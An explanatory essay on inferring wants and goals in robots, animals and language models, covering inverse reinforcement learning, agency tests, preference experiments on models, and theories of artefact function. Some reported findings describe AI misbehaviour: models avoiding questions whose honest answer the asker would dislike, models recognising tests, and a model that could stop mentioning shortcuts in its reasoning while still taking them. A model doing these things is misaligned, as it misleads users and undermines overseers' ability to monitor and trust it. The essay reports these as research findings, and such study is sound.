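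The bigger difficulty in inferring a want is that the same field can guide two systems to opposite places. One robot can drive towards a lamp while another drives away from it in the same light. Field theorists accept that a system's internal workings matter. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) acknowledges that the beetle could not leave the dung pile without its visual system and motor controls. But the observer still has to work out the goal from how each system responds.

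### Working back from actions to goals

One way to infer what a system wants from its behaviour is inverse planning. An observer assumes something about how the system plans, then works out which goal would have made its actions likely. This reverses ordinary planning, which finds actions that achieve a given goal.

Suppose the robot comes to a junction with the fruit on the left and the charger on the right. The observer thinks that a robot seeking fruit would turn left with probability 0.9, and that a robot seeking the charger would turn left with probability 0.3, perhaps because it sometimes takes a longer way round. Before watching, the observer considers both goals equally likely. If the robot turns left, Bayes' rule gives

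P(fruit | left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

If the robot then turns left at a similar junction, and the turns are independent once we know the goal, the probability that it is seeking fruit rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09), or 0.9. A right turn at a third junction would lower the probability to about 0.56, since a robot seeking fruit would rarely turn right.

The calculation treats the two left turns as independent. If a jammed wheel caused both, the second adds almost no evidence. The result also depends on which goals the observer has thought of, because the calculation divides probability only among those. Suppose the observer adds a third goal, rolling pears off the belt, which would make the robot turn left just as often as seeking fruit does. If all three goals start out equally probable, two left turns now give seeking fruit and rolling pears a probability of about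 0.47 each.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a system's goal from long sequences of actions. It describes the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state, and looks for a function that would explain the behaviour. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), methods from 2000 onwards looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour most outperformed the alternatives. Since 2008 most have assumed "noisy rationality", under which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the action's value to the system and β measures how reliably the system picks the better action. At β = 0 the system acts at random, so its behaviour provides no evidence about its goal.

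A machine that has learned the reward function can adapt when circumstances change. If someone rearranges the warehouse, the robot's old turns become useless, but the machine can work out new ones to deliver the fruit. It might also do the job better than the system it observed.

Noisy rationality allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones. People repeatedly make the same mistakes, such as discounting the future inconsistently, forgetting things and holding false beliefs. An observer who treats these mistakes as random will eventually conclude that the person wants the results. Some researchers therefore infer particular biases and preferences together, but they have to decide in advance which biases to look for.

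### Goals that fit equally well

Several reward functions can fit the behaviour of even a perfectly rational system. Doubling every reward or adding 10 to each one doesn't change which plan is best. This ambiguity is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. A less obvious ambiguity comes from reward shaping, a technique engineers use to help machines learn faster.

Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which rewards lose value with each step. Take any function Φ that assigns a bounded number to each state, and define a new reward function:

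R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an endless run, all but one of the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in Φ(s₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The robot can't change where it starts, so every plan's total changes by the same amount and the ranking of plans stays the same.

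Suppose R rewards the robot only for putting a pear in the crate, while Φ is higher the closer the robot is to the crate. R′ then also rewards it for approaching the crate. A robot that plans far enough ahead behaves identically under either function, so an observer can't tell from its behaviour which one it has. But the difference could matter to an engineer who copied the reward function into a simpler machine. A robot that looks only one step ahead would have no reason to move under R unless it was already at the crate, but under R′ it would head for the crate immediately.

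Armstrong and Mindermann show that the ambiguity is much worse when the observer doesn't know how well the system plans. They describe a planner p as a rule that takes in a reward function R and produces a policy, which specifies what the system does in every state. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any planner there is an opposite planner, −p, which does what p would do if every reward changed sign. Giving the opposite planner the opposite rewards reverses the sign twice, so

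(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A robot that wants charge and plans well will act exactly like one that wants to avoid charge and plans as badly as possible. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because the planner might produce that behaviour whatever the reward.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a system's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards. Suppose the sensible explanation is that a robot wants to reach its charger and plans well. The opposite explanation, that it wants to avoid the charger and plans as badly as possible, is about as simple, because it adds only two minus signs to the program. Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one. In one, the system cares about nothing and has a planner that always produces the observed behaviour.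 In another, it gets a reward for doing whatever it does. A realistic account of a person's biases and preferences needs a much longer program.

This argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right answer happens to be the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their argument to languages that most people would consider reasonable. They don't claim that inverse reinforcement learning is useless, and it works well on many well-specified problems. People also often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they share assumptions about how others plan.

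When behaviour is ambiguous, the want an observer infers depends mostly on those assumptions. Someone who keeps smoking but says they want to stop might want cigarettes and be good at getting them, or want to stop and be bad at stopping. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation would not settle which is true.

### New surroundings, interventions and mechanisms

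Changing the surroundings can still separate goals if the observer can assume that the system plans well. If the robot always turns left at the junction, its reward might be for turning left or for reaching the crate, and the observer can find out which by moving the crate to the right. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showing that optimal behaviour across every possible set of surroundings resolves this kind of ambiguity. In Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up, the reward depends on the current state and action, so a reward for turning left stops matching a reward for approaching the crate once left leads somewhere else. If the reward can also depend on the next state, as it does in the shaping formula, changing the layout can't separate R from R′, because the terms cancel in every layout.

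*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this sort of intervention as the test of whether something is an agent. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe completely stops the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3. Now suppose the experimenter makes the ice more slippery, so that the mouse goes the wrong way with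 probability 0.75. The two probabilities of getting the cheese swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese should try to go left, while one that merely likes running to the right will keep trying to go right.

The mouse has to know about the change, or at least have time to learn about it. If it doesn't adapt, it might not want the cheese, or it might not have understood the ice. This is easier to check with people, because the experimenter can tell them what has changed.

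The test also separates the marble from the mouse, because the marble would still roll to the bottom of the bowl if doing so set off a spring that threw it out. The test excludes some less obvious cases too. If someone rewires a heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they say training can be an agent even though the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

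Many people will find this test too strict for wants. A robot with a frozen policy that finds its way round any pallet seems to want to reach the crate, even if it would keep steering wrongly after someone swapped the wires to its wheels. It might be better to consider how many kinds of change a system can adapt to. This robot handles obstacles but not swapped wires. The more kinds of change a system can adapt to, the safer it is to predict its behaviour from a goal.

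Examining a system's internals can help when its behaviour fits more than one goal. If an engineer finds that a pear-sorting robot has a counter for sorted pears and a routine that searches for plans to raise it, that is evidence against the hypothesis that the robot wants fewer sorted pears but plans badly. The engineer still has to decide which part of the program counts as the goal and which as the planner, and the program may not divide neatly into the two. Such parts are much harder to find in a trained neural network than in handwritten code.

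### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Inverse reinforcement learning infers which goal a system has, while *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how strongly the system's behaviour supports the idea that it has a goal at all. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Its score measures how much better a goal predicts each action than a random guess does.

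Suppose a mouse can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The observer supposes that it values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1, and predicts its actions with the noisy-rationality formula, adjusting β until the predictions fit as well as possible. For a single decision between n actions, the score is

max over β of E[log π_β(d | s)] − log(1/n)

where π_β(d | s) is the probability that the formula gives to the mouse's actual move d when the cheese is at s, and E is the average over what the mouse does. The best β is log 2, which predicts that the mouse will go for the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

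The score doesn't depend on the units of value, and it is zero for any outcome the system can't affect. But it doesn't distinguish pursuing something from avoiding it. If the fruit robot turns left towards the fruit 90% of the time, it scores about 0.37 for seeking fruit. It also scores 0.37 for seeking the charger on its right, because "avoids the charger" predicts its turns equally well. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes this could give a negative score to a system that does worse than chance.

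They also tested the measure in a small simulated world, where an agent had to cross a windy four-by-ten grid without falling off a cliff. Making the agent's actions more random lowered its score, as expected. When they kept its policy optimal but enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the score for the enlarged goal also fell. More policies could now reach that goal by luck, so reaching it was weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they searched for whichever goal best predicted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, an online essay, also corrects for easy goals, by subtracting a measure of how easily random behaviour reaches the goal.

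The measure can also make a means look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it will score at least as highly for the earlier one. So if the robot's turns affect the day's sorting only through the charge in its battery, the robot will appear to want charge at least as much as sorted fruit.

The choice of variables matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same state gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would show very little. A low score could also mean that the researchers didn't measure the outcome the system was pursuing. Recordings alone aren't enough to calculate the score, because researchers must also be able to run other policies in the same environment.

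If we treat the marble's movement as a decision between left and right, "it wants to reach the bottom" predicts every move, so the marble scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. The comparison with random guessing is too generous, because we can already predict marbles well without mentioning goals. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a better comparison, between the hypothesis that a system is an agent with a goal and the hypothesis that it is "just a device". Kenton and colleagues object that this method still considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. It also works poorly for very simple choices, where a description of the behaviour is already too short for a goal to shorten it.

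### Predictions and internal states

MacDermott and colleagues call Dennett's view instrumentalist, because it treats a goal as a tool for prediction. On this view, the robot wants fruit if assuming that it does is the most useful way to predict its behaviour. Biologists sometimes defend talk of goals on similar grounds. *Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goal-directedness in biology, recommends goal-directed models as a complement to mechanistic ones, partly because of the experiments they suggest.

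McShea and Babcock hold that wanting, preferring and intending are brain states that push an animal to act, and that thinking alone cannot do this. McShea had already argued in *Machine wanting* (2013) that wants are physical things or events, so a machine that only performed logic would never want anything. In the minimal sense used here, such a machine could still have wants if its actions pursued an outcome. McShea thinks wants probably depend on a neural field that guides behaviour, but on the page *Recent Research* he calls this application of the theory speculative.

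The two views disagree about an example from McShea and Babcock. Someone decides to clear the pine cones from their yard. They stop for a snack and deal with a text message, but eventually they do it, although they would rather do almost anything else. An observer trying to predict their behaviour would say that they want a clear yard. McShea and Babcock say that the person doesn't want to clean up at all, and that the intention is the net result of many competing wants. Both descriptions can be true if the observer is describing the goal of the behaviour and McShea and Babcock are describing what produces it. Okasha, a philosopher of biology, similarly separates the debate about apparent goal-directedness in living things from the debate about whether animals are capable of "goal-directed behavior" as students of animal minds use the term.

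Mistakes are harder for the predictive view to explain. If a robot puts pears in the apple crate every time, the best prediction is that it will do so again, which may seem to imply that it wants them there. We would need something besides its record to call this an error. Barandiaran and Rama propose in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that an organism's self-maintenance supplies the standard for error, but that wouldn't help with a robot that doesn't maintain itself. A defender of prediction could instead consider a wider range of behaviour. If the robot stops making the mistake once someone cleans its camera, "it wants pears in the pear crate but can't see well" lets us predict more of its behaviour than "it wants pears in the apple crate" does.

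Considering a wider range of circumstances also answers the common worry that two systems can behave identically for different reasons. Suppose two robots put pears in a crate, one steering by its camera and the other replaying yesterday's movements. They will behave identically if nobody has moved anything overnight, but if someone moves the crate, the second robot will drop its pears on the floor. The internal difference affects what the robots would do, so a good predictor has to take account of it.

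Examining a system's internal states doesn't remove the need for interpretation either. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, define an agent by whether its internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about surroundings it can't fully observe. Under part of their definition, even a machine with no outputs, and so no influence on the world, can be interpreted as modelling its influence. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, they ignore how the machine came to exist, so a thermostat's designers would be irrelevant to whether it is an agent.

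The views conflict completely only when an internal difference would never affect behaviour. Two robots with the shaped and unshaped rewards, R and R′, would act alike in every warehouse as long as both planned well and discounted the future equally. They want the same thing if a want is whatever best predicts behaviour, but they might not if it is an internal state, and an engineer could find out by reading their code. The predictive view is enough for most purposes, since an observer usually wants to know what a system will do. But anyone who intends to retrain the robots, shorten their planning or copy their rewards into another machine needs to know which reward function each one has.

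## Measuring what language models seem to want

A language model can answer questions about what it wants, which a mink or a fruit robot cannot. Its answers are hard to trust, because training shapes what a model says as well as what it does. Researchers therefore also look at which of two described options a model picks, what it does when a choice has drawbacks, and what happens inside it as it chooses. None of these tests can show whether a model feels anything, but a want in the minimal sense doesn't require feeling.

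### What a model says it prefers

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave three open-ended prompts to three of Anthropic's Claude models, 100 times each. "Consciousness" came up as a keyword 80 times when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 what it would most like to talk about or work on, and 25 times when they only invited it to talk about anything it liked.

A topic that recurs in a model's answers is a good candidate for something the model will also choose. But the answers on their own are weak evidence of a want, because a company can train them directly. Tagliabue and Dung also gave various models a wellbeing questionnaire, and most of the commercial ones refused to answer, at rates as high as 80 to 100%. The researchers attribute the refusals to training that discourages models from describing themselves in emotional terms. They point out that neither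 a denial nor an affirmation is evidence if a company trained the model to give it.

Training could also change what a model says about its behaviour without a matching change in the behaviour. If a company penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Anyone who counted only the mentions would then overestimate how much the training had changed what the model pursued.

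### Fitting a ranking to forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used forced choices instead of open questions. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and showed them in pairs to 23 models. Each model had to choose the state it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each option.

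They then fitted a utility, a number for how much the model values something, to each outcome. Their method treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick x 84% of the time. This allows a model to waver between two options without counting as inconsistent.

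The fitted utilities predicted choices better in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that answered by flipping a coin would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Later work supports the finding of coherence. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings to the choices of seven newer models and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

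OpenAI's GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this exchange rate by fitting a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. The rate is 10 when Δb is 2.3 times a. A model that hardly responds to the number of lives has a small a, so even a slight preference between countries can produce a very large exchange rate.

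It is unclear whether such answers show wants, because answering "A" brings about neither option. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as one of stated preferences. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which is further evidence of coherence, but these choices were hypothetical too.

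### When the format changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries only because it had to choose. They asked it to compare lives in 11 countries, two countries at a time, on a scale of four answers that each favoured one of the two. The model favoured some countries over others. When they repeated the comparisons with a fifth answer, "No preference", it chose that answer every time.

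GPT-4o may still have had a preference. Someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee may say "either" when a host offers both, but take the tea if the host insists on an answer. GPT-4o may also have learned that treating all lives as equal is the approved answer. But the result does show that a ranking from forced choices can't predict what a model will do when it is free not to choose. The ranking might still matter for an agent that has to choose, such as one deciding where to send the only ambulance.

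Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, changing only the order of the answers or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. In a hiring exercise, asking for reasons before a rating substantially changed some ratings. A want that depends on the order of the answers is a poor guide to what the model will do elsewhere.

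In a forced choice, a model may also favour an option because of its position. Averaging over both orders cancels out a habit of picking the first option, but it makes a model that always picks the first look indifferent. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models in *AI Revealed Preferences*. In one experiment, six of them favoured one position strongly enough to pick it about 76% of the time or more when the two options were equally attractive.

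### Making models do what they choose

Wang and colleagues required each model to start on whichever task it picked. In one experiment, the model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, models generally picked the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. The difference was larger in more capable models, which is surprising because companies sell these models partly to do tedious work.

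In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, and based another 20 on what models had written when told to write about anything they liked. Nearly every model liked these 20 best. The models' free writing and their forced choices therefore point to the same want, which is better evidence than either alone. But language models helped write the 20 questions, and the study found that models prefer well-written questions, so style might explain some of the result.

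The models also avoided questions when the asker would probably dislike the honest answer. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions, the same trend Mazeika and colleagues had found in choices between described outcomes. In a third experiment, which used professional tasks, the trend was no longer statistically significant once Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong habit of choosing by position.

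When a model has to do the task it chooses, its choice has a result, so it is better evidence of a want than a choice between imaginary options. It is weaker evidence of how strong the want is. A mink has to work to push a heavy door, but nobody knows whether writing a long list is any burden to a language model. The cause of the preference is also uncertain. A model might avoid tedium because its training text came from people who do, or because of something in its later training. Wang and colleagues could not compare the models with versions from before that later training.

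Anthropic tests task preferences in the welfare assessments it publishes with some new models. *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how models chose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 3,600 artificial ones. The best predictors of whether models preferred a task were how helpful, harmless and difficult it was. Mythos Preview's choices were more strongly linked to difficulty than those of any other model tested. It was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex tasks that leave room for independent exploration.

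Anthropic trains its models to be helpful and harmless, so their preference for helpful and harmless tasks is unsurprising. Their preference for difficult tasks is more informative, though training on hard problems might explain that too. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is a problem for all these tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety, concludes that the model's internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

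### Putting a price on a preference

Tagliabue and Dung's second kind of evidence comes from a test closer to the mink's weighted doors. They let each model move through a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters. One room had letters about topics the model had said it liked, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks or criticism of the model. In some sessions, the model paid coins to enter a room, 20 for its favourite topics and 2 for the criticism. In others, it earned coins for entering, 2 for its favourite topics and 20 for the criticism. Each model had ten sessions under each set of rules.

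The table gives the average number of letters that each model read per session, first about its favourite topics and then containing criticism.

| Model | No coins | Favourite topics cost most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 and 2.0 | 6.0 and 4.0 | 3.6 and 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 and 2.3 | 3.8 and 3.6 | 2.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 and 2.4 | 3.3 and 2.8 | 2.3 and 5.8 |

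Without coins, the two newer models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, read more letters about the topics they had said they liked than letters of any other kind. Opus 4 continued to read more of these letters under all the rules, but when criticism paid more, its preference almost vanished and Sonnet 4 switched to reading the criticism. Sonnet 3.7's stated preferences barely predicted what it read under any of the rules.

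The coins bought nothing except entry to rooms, and nobody explained why a model should save or earn them. It is therefore hard to know whether a model that collected coins wanted them or guessed that collecting them was the point of the exercise. Some sessions ended with a model going in and out of the criticism room for coins without reading anything. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty left, and Sonnet 4 didn't realise that one payment allowed it to keep reading. Like the robot with an out-of-date map, a model may fail to get what it wants because it misunderstands its situation.

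Other tests with penalties have also given mixed results. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (*Beyond Mimicry*, 2025) gave eight models six scenarios in which getting the most points could bring a penalty, such as being shut down. The severity of the scenario had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. The estimated point at which the model would change its choice fell within the range tested in only 15 of those 23.

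*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to questions with their behaviour in games. It estimates the models' preferences from their answers, then uses those estimates to predict their choices in the last round of each game, when there is nothing left to plan for. The predictions differed from the actual choices most consistently on how much money the model itself received.

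### Whether a preferred outcome makes a model try harder

People often work harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do too, using the rankings of outcomes they had fitted to seven models. They asked each model to enter a competition by writing an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical incident or a translation. They told the model that if its work won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome near the top of its ranking and once for an outcome near the bottom. A panel of three language models then picked the better piece without knowing which outcome the writer had been offered.

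Zhou and Ackerman also made other changes to the prompts, to check whether the panel could detect a difference in quality.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of no stated outcome | 40.5% |

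The first result is no better than chance. The models produced better work when asked to, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred didn't lead them to do so. Letting them reason before writing an essay made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking should not count as evidence that a model's preferences motivate its behaviour elsewhere.

This is strong evidence about effort, but effort is only one way to pursue an outcome. A translator may care which charity wins a prize and still translate equally well for both. The models may also not have believed that the sponsor existed, although the drop in quality for harmful outcomes suggests that they gave the promised outcomes some weight. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did match their donation advice and their refusals. A model's wants might therefore affect what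 it recommends more than how hard it works.

### Looking for preferences inside a model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from them. A linear probe predicts a utility from a list of activations x as w·x + b, where the weights w and constant b are learned in training. Mazeika and colleagues found that in larger models, probes could predict choices almost as well as the utilities they had fitted directly.

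A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about its preferences, but not that the model uses that information. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They estimated the utilities of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B from each model's choices between tasks in a pool of 6,000, then trained probes on the models' activations. The probes' predictions for new tasks correlated with the fitted utilities at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. These probes predicted better than probes trained on a separate program's representation of the same text, so the tasks' subject matter probably doesn't fully account for the predictions.

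The researchers then altered Gemma's activations while it was choosing, adding a multiple of w to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the direction and size of the change. A random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that the activations the probe found help to cause Gemma's choices. The same methods did not work on Qwen, so the finding may not apply to other models.

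Evidence from a model's internal representations can also support what the model says. According to *Model Welfare*, notes on the same Anthropic assessment, Mythos Preview's expressed preferences correlated with readings from emotion probes. These probes detect representations of emotion concepts, which a model could have without feeling the emotions. Gilg and colleagues similarly warn that their results don't show that models have experiences that feel good or bad.

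### The model, the character or the prompt

A chatbot normally writes as a helpful assistant, a character it was trained to play. A prompt can make the same model play a different character. Any want that an experiment finds might therefore belong to the model or to the assistant character, or it might only be an effect of the prompt's wording.

If a want comes from the prompt, it should disappear when the wording changes. Gilg and colleagues made a model favour tasks about cheese by telling it "you adore cheese". Whether the system itself wants this depends on where we draw its boundary. A system that includes the instruction wants tasks about cheese, but the model alone may not.

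A want that belongs to a character should survive rewording but change when the model plays someone else. Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character and compared the probe's scores for harmful and harmless tasks. Harmful tasks scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones when Gemma played its usual assistant, but 1.15 points higher when it played the evil character. The preference for harmless tasks therefore seems to belong to the assistant rather than to Gemma in every role. It still matters, because most users only ever interact with the assistant.

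The characters do share some of the machinery behind their choices, but that doesn't mean they want the same things. The probe trained on the assistant predicted the evil character's preferences better than the assistant's own preferences did. Altering activations along the assistant's w also changed the choices of all six other characters.

To show that a want belongs to the model itself, researchers would have to find it in many of the characters the model plays, including ones with no reason to have it. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to avoid real-estate tasks, but they tested only the models' default characters. If a model also avoided these tasks when playing a pirate, a nurse and an estate agent, we would have more reason to think the want was the model's own. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference shared by all their characters and found no clear evidence of one.

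The persona a model shows may also depend on who is asking. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, a blog post on model welfare, thezvi worries that Anthropic may treat what a model tells its staff in an obvious welfare assessment as the true model, when it could be one persona among many. Offering the model the same choices during ordinary work, without mentioning welfare, would help test this.

Even the shared machinery may depend on how the model acquired the character. Gilg and colleagues created most of their characters with prompts. When they used a version of Qwen that had been further trained to behave as a sadist, a probe trained on the assistant predicted almost nothing about the sadist's preferences, and a probe trained on the sadist predicted almost nothing about the assistant's. Qwen is larger than Gemma, so the difference might come from the model's size rather than the extra training. Training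 Gemma to behave as the same sadist would help separate the two explanations.

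## Purposes that designers and users assign

Two companies can run identical copies of a language model, one to answer customers' complaints and the other to summarise court judgments, and nobody could tell each copy's purpose by examining the model alone. To find out, an observer can ask the designer, read the system's documentation, watch people use it, or ask why people keep making systems like it.

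Designers and users can disagree about the purpose of even a simple object, and users can give a purpose to a thing that has no designer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* discusses the standard definition of an artefact as something that a person made intentionally for a purpose. A path worn by people walking from the kitchen to the vegetable garden doesn't meet that definition, because nobody meant to make it. But if they later sweep the leaves off it, they clearly have a purpose for it. Someone can also use a shell from the beach as a paperweight without altering it.

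Use can also leave evidence. A stone becomes round if someone keeps hammering with it, so an archaeologist may recognise it as a hammer long after its user has died. The wear is weaker evidence of what the user was trying to make than of the stone's use as a hammer.

### Four theories and three awkward objects

Philosophers have several theories of what gives an artefact its function, meaning what it is for rather than everything it happens to do. Three cases show how these theories differ. A kettle no longer heats because its element has burned out. A decorator opens a tin of paint with a screwdriver. Doctors first prescribed minoxidil for high blood pressure, but some patients grew extra hair, and the manufacturer later sold it as a baldness treatment.

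| A thing is for doing F if | Broken kettle | Screwdriver | Minoxidil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone designs, makes or uses it to do F | Still for boiling water | For opening tins, if users' intentions count | For growing hair once someone intends that |
| It has a justified place in a plan for using it to do F | Doubtful once the owner knows it is broken | For opening tins if someone passes on the method | For growing hair once there is a tested treatment |
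| People made more of its kind because earlier ones did F | Still for boiling water | Not for opening tins, unless that helps explain why people make screwdrivers | For growing hair once that keeps it in production |
| It can do F, which helps explain what a larger system can do | Not for boiling water | For opening tins, as part of a decorator's kit | For either, depending on what we want to explain |

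The intention-based theory, in the top row, accounts well for the functions of things that have never worked. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of an amulet against the evil eye, which is for protection even though there is no evil eye. Similarly, an early zip that jams is still for joining two edges of cloth. But the theory doesn't cover functions that nobody intends. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity without anyone in the tribe intending it to, and sociologists want to call this a function.

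The philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas start from plans. *Developing plans of use* treats designing and using as actions that follow plans, where a plan is an ordered series of considered actions that serve as means to a goal. The plan for a kettle is to fill it, switch it on, wait and pour. On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, a person may ascribe the function of boiling water to a kettle if three conditions hold:

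1. The person believes that the kettle can boil water, and that the plan works partly for this reason.
2. The person can justify these beliefs, for example from physics or from what the maker has told them.
3. Whoever developed the plan chose the kettle for this capacity and passed the plan on to others.

The amulet fails the second condition because nobody can justify the belief that it wards off the evil eye. A decorator who improvises with a screwdriver fails the third, but would meet it by teaching the trick to an apprentice. The theory therefore gives a reason to take a manufacturer's instructions more seriously than a passing whim. Its weak point is the broken kettle. Under a strict reading of the first condition, anyone who knows that the element has burned out cannot say that the kettle is for boiling water, yet people would say this when asking for a refund.

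Theories based on selection history better explain why a kettle that never boils water is still for boiling water. In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Taken literally, this also fails for a kettle that boils nothing. Ruth Millikan's version bases the kettle's function on its ancestors instead. Manufacturers copied earlier kettles because those boiled water, so this one is for boiling water even if it never does. The first kettle had no ancestors, however. Millikan allows a new device to derive its function from its maker's intention, so her account still depends on the designer in such cases.

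On Robert Cummins's 1975 account, a part's function is whatever it can do that helps to explain a capacity of the system containing it, as the heart's pumping helps to explain circulation. This suits an engineer who has taken apart an unfamiliar machine. But on this account, a kettle that can't boil water doesn't have the function of boiling water, so it can't be failing to perform that function. The account also makes it easy for something to have a function. The steam from a working kettle could help someone to loosen wallpaper, which would give the kettle another function.

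Artiga combines intention with history. An effect F is a "paradigm" case of an artefact's function if people have reproduced things of that type partly because they did F, and some agent with control designs, makes or intends to use this one to do F. Boiling water meets both conditions for a kettle. Opening tins with a screwdriver meets only the condition about intention, so it is at best a marginal function. Minoxidil shows why it is useful to treat function as a matter of degree, because growing hair was at first a side effect, then something a few people wanted from the drug, and finally a reason to manufacture it. The account fits amulets less well. No amulet has ever protected anyone from the evil eye, so protection is at best a marginal function, even though it is the reason people give for wearing one.

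Assigned purposes are a narrower category than functions. A totem pole's effect on the tribe becomes an assigned purpose only when somebody wants the pole for that effect. An object's history and use are still valuable evidence of its assigned purposes, because a company rarely keeps making something for years unless buyers want it for some purpose.

### Intended purpose in European law

Article 3(12) of the European Union's AI Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, and technical documentation. The provider is the company or person who develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name.

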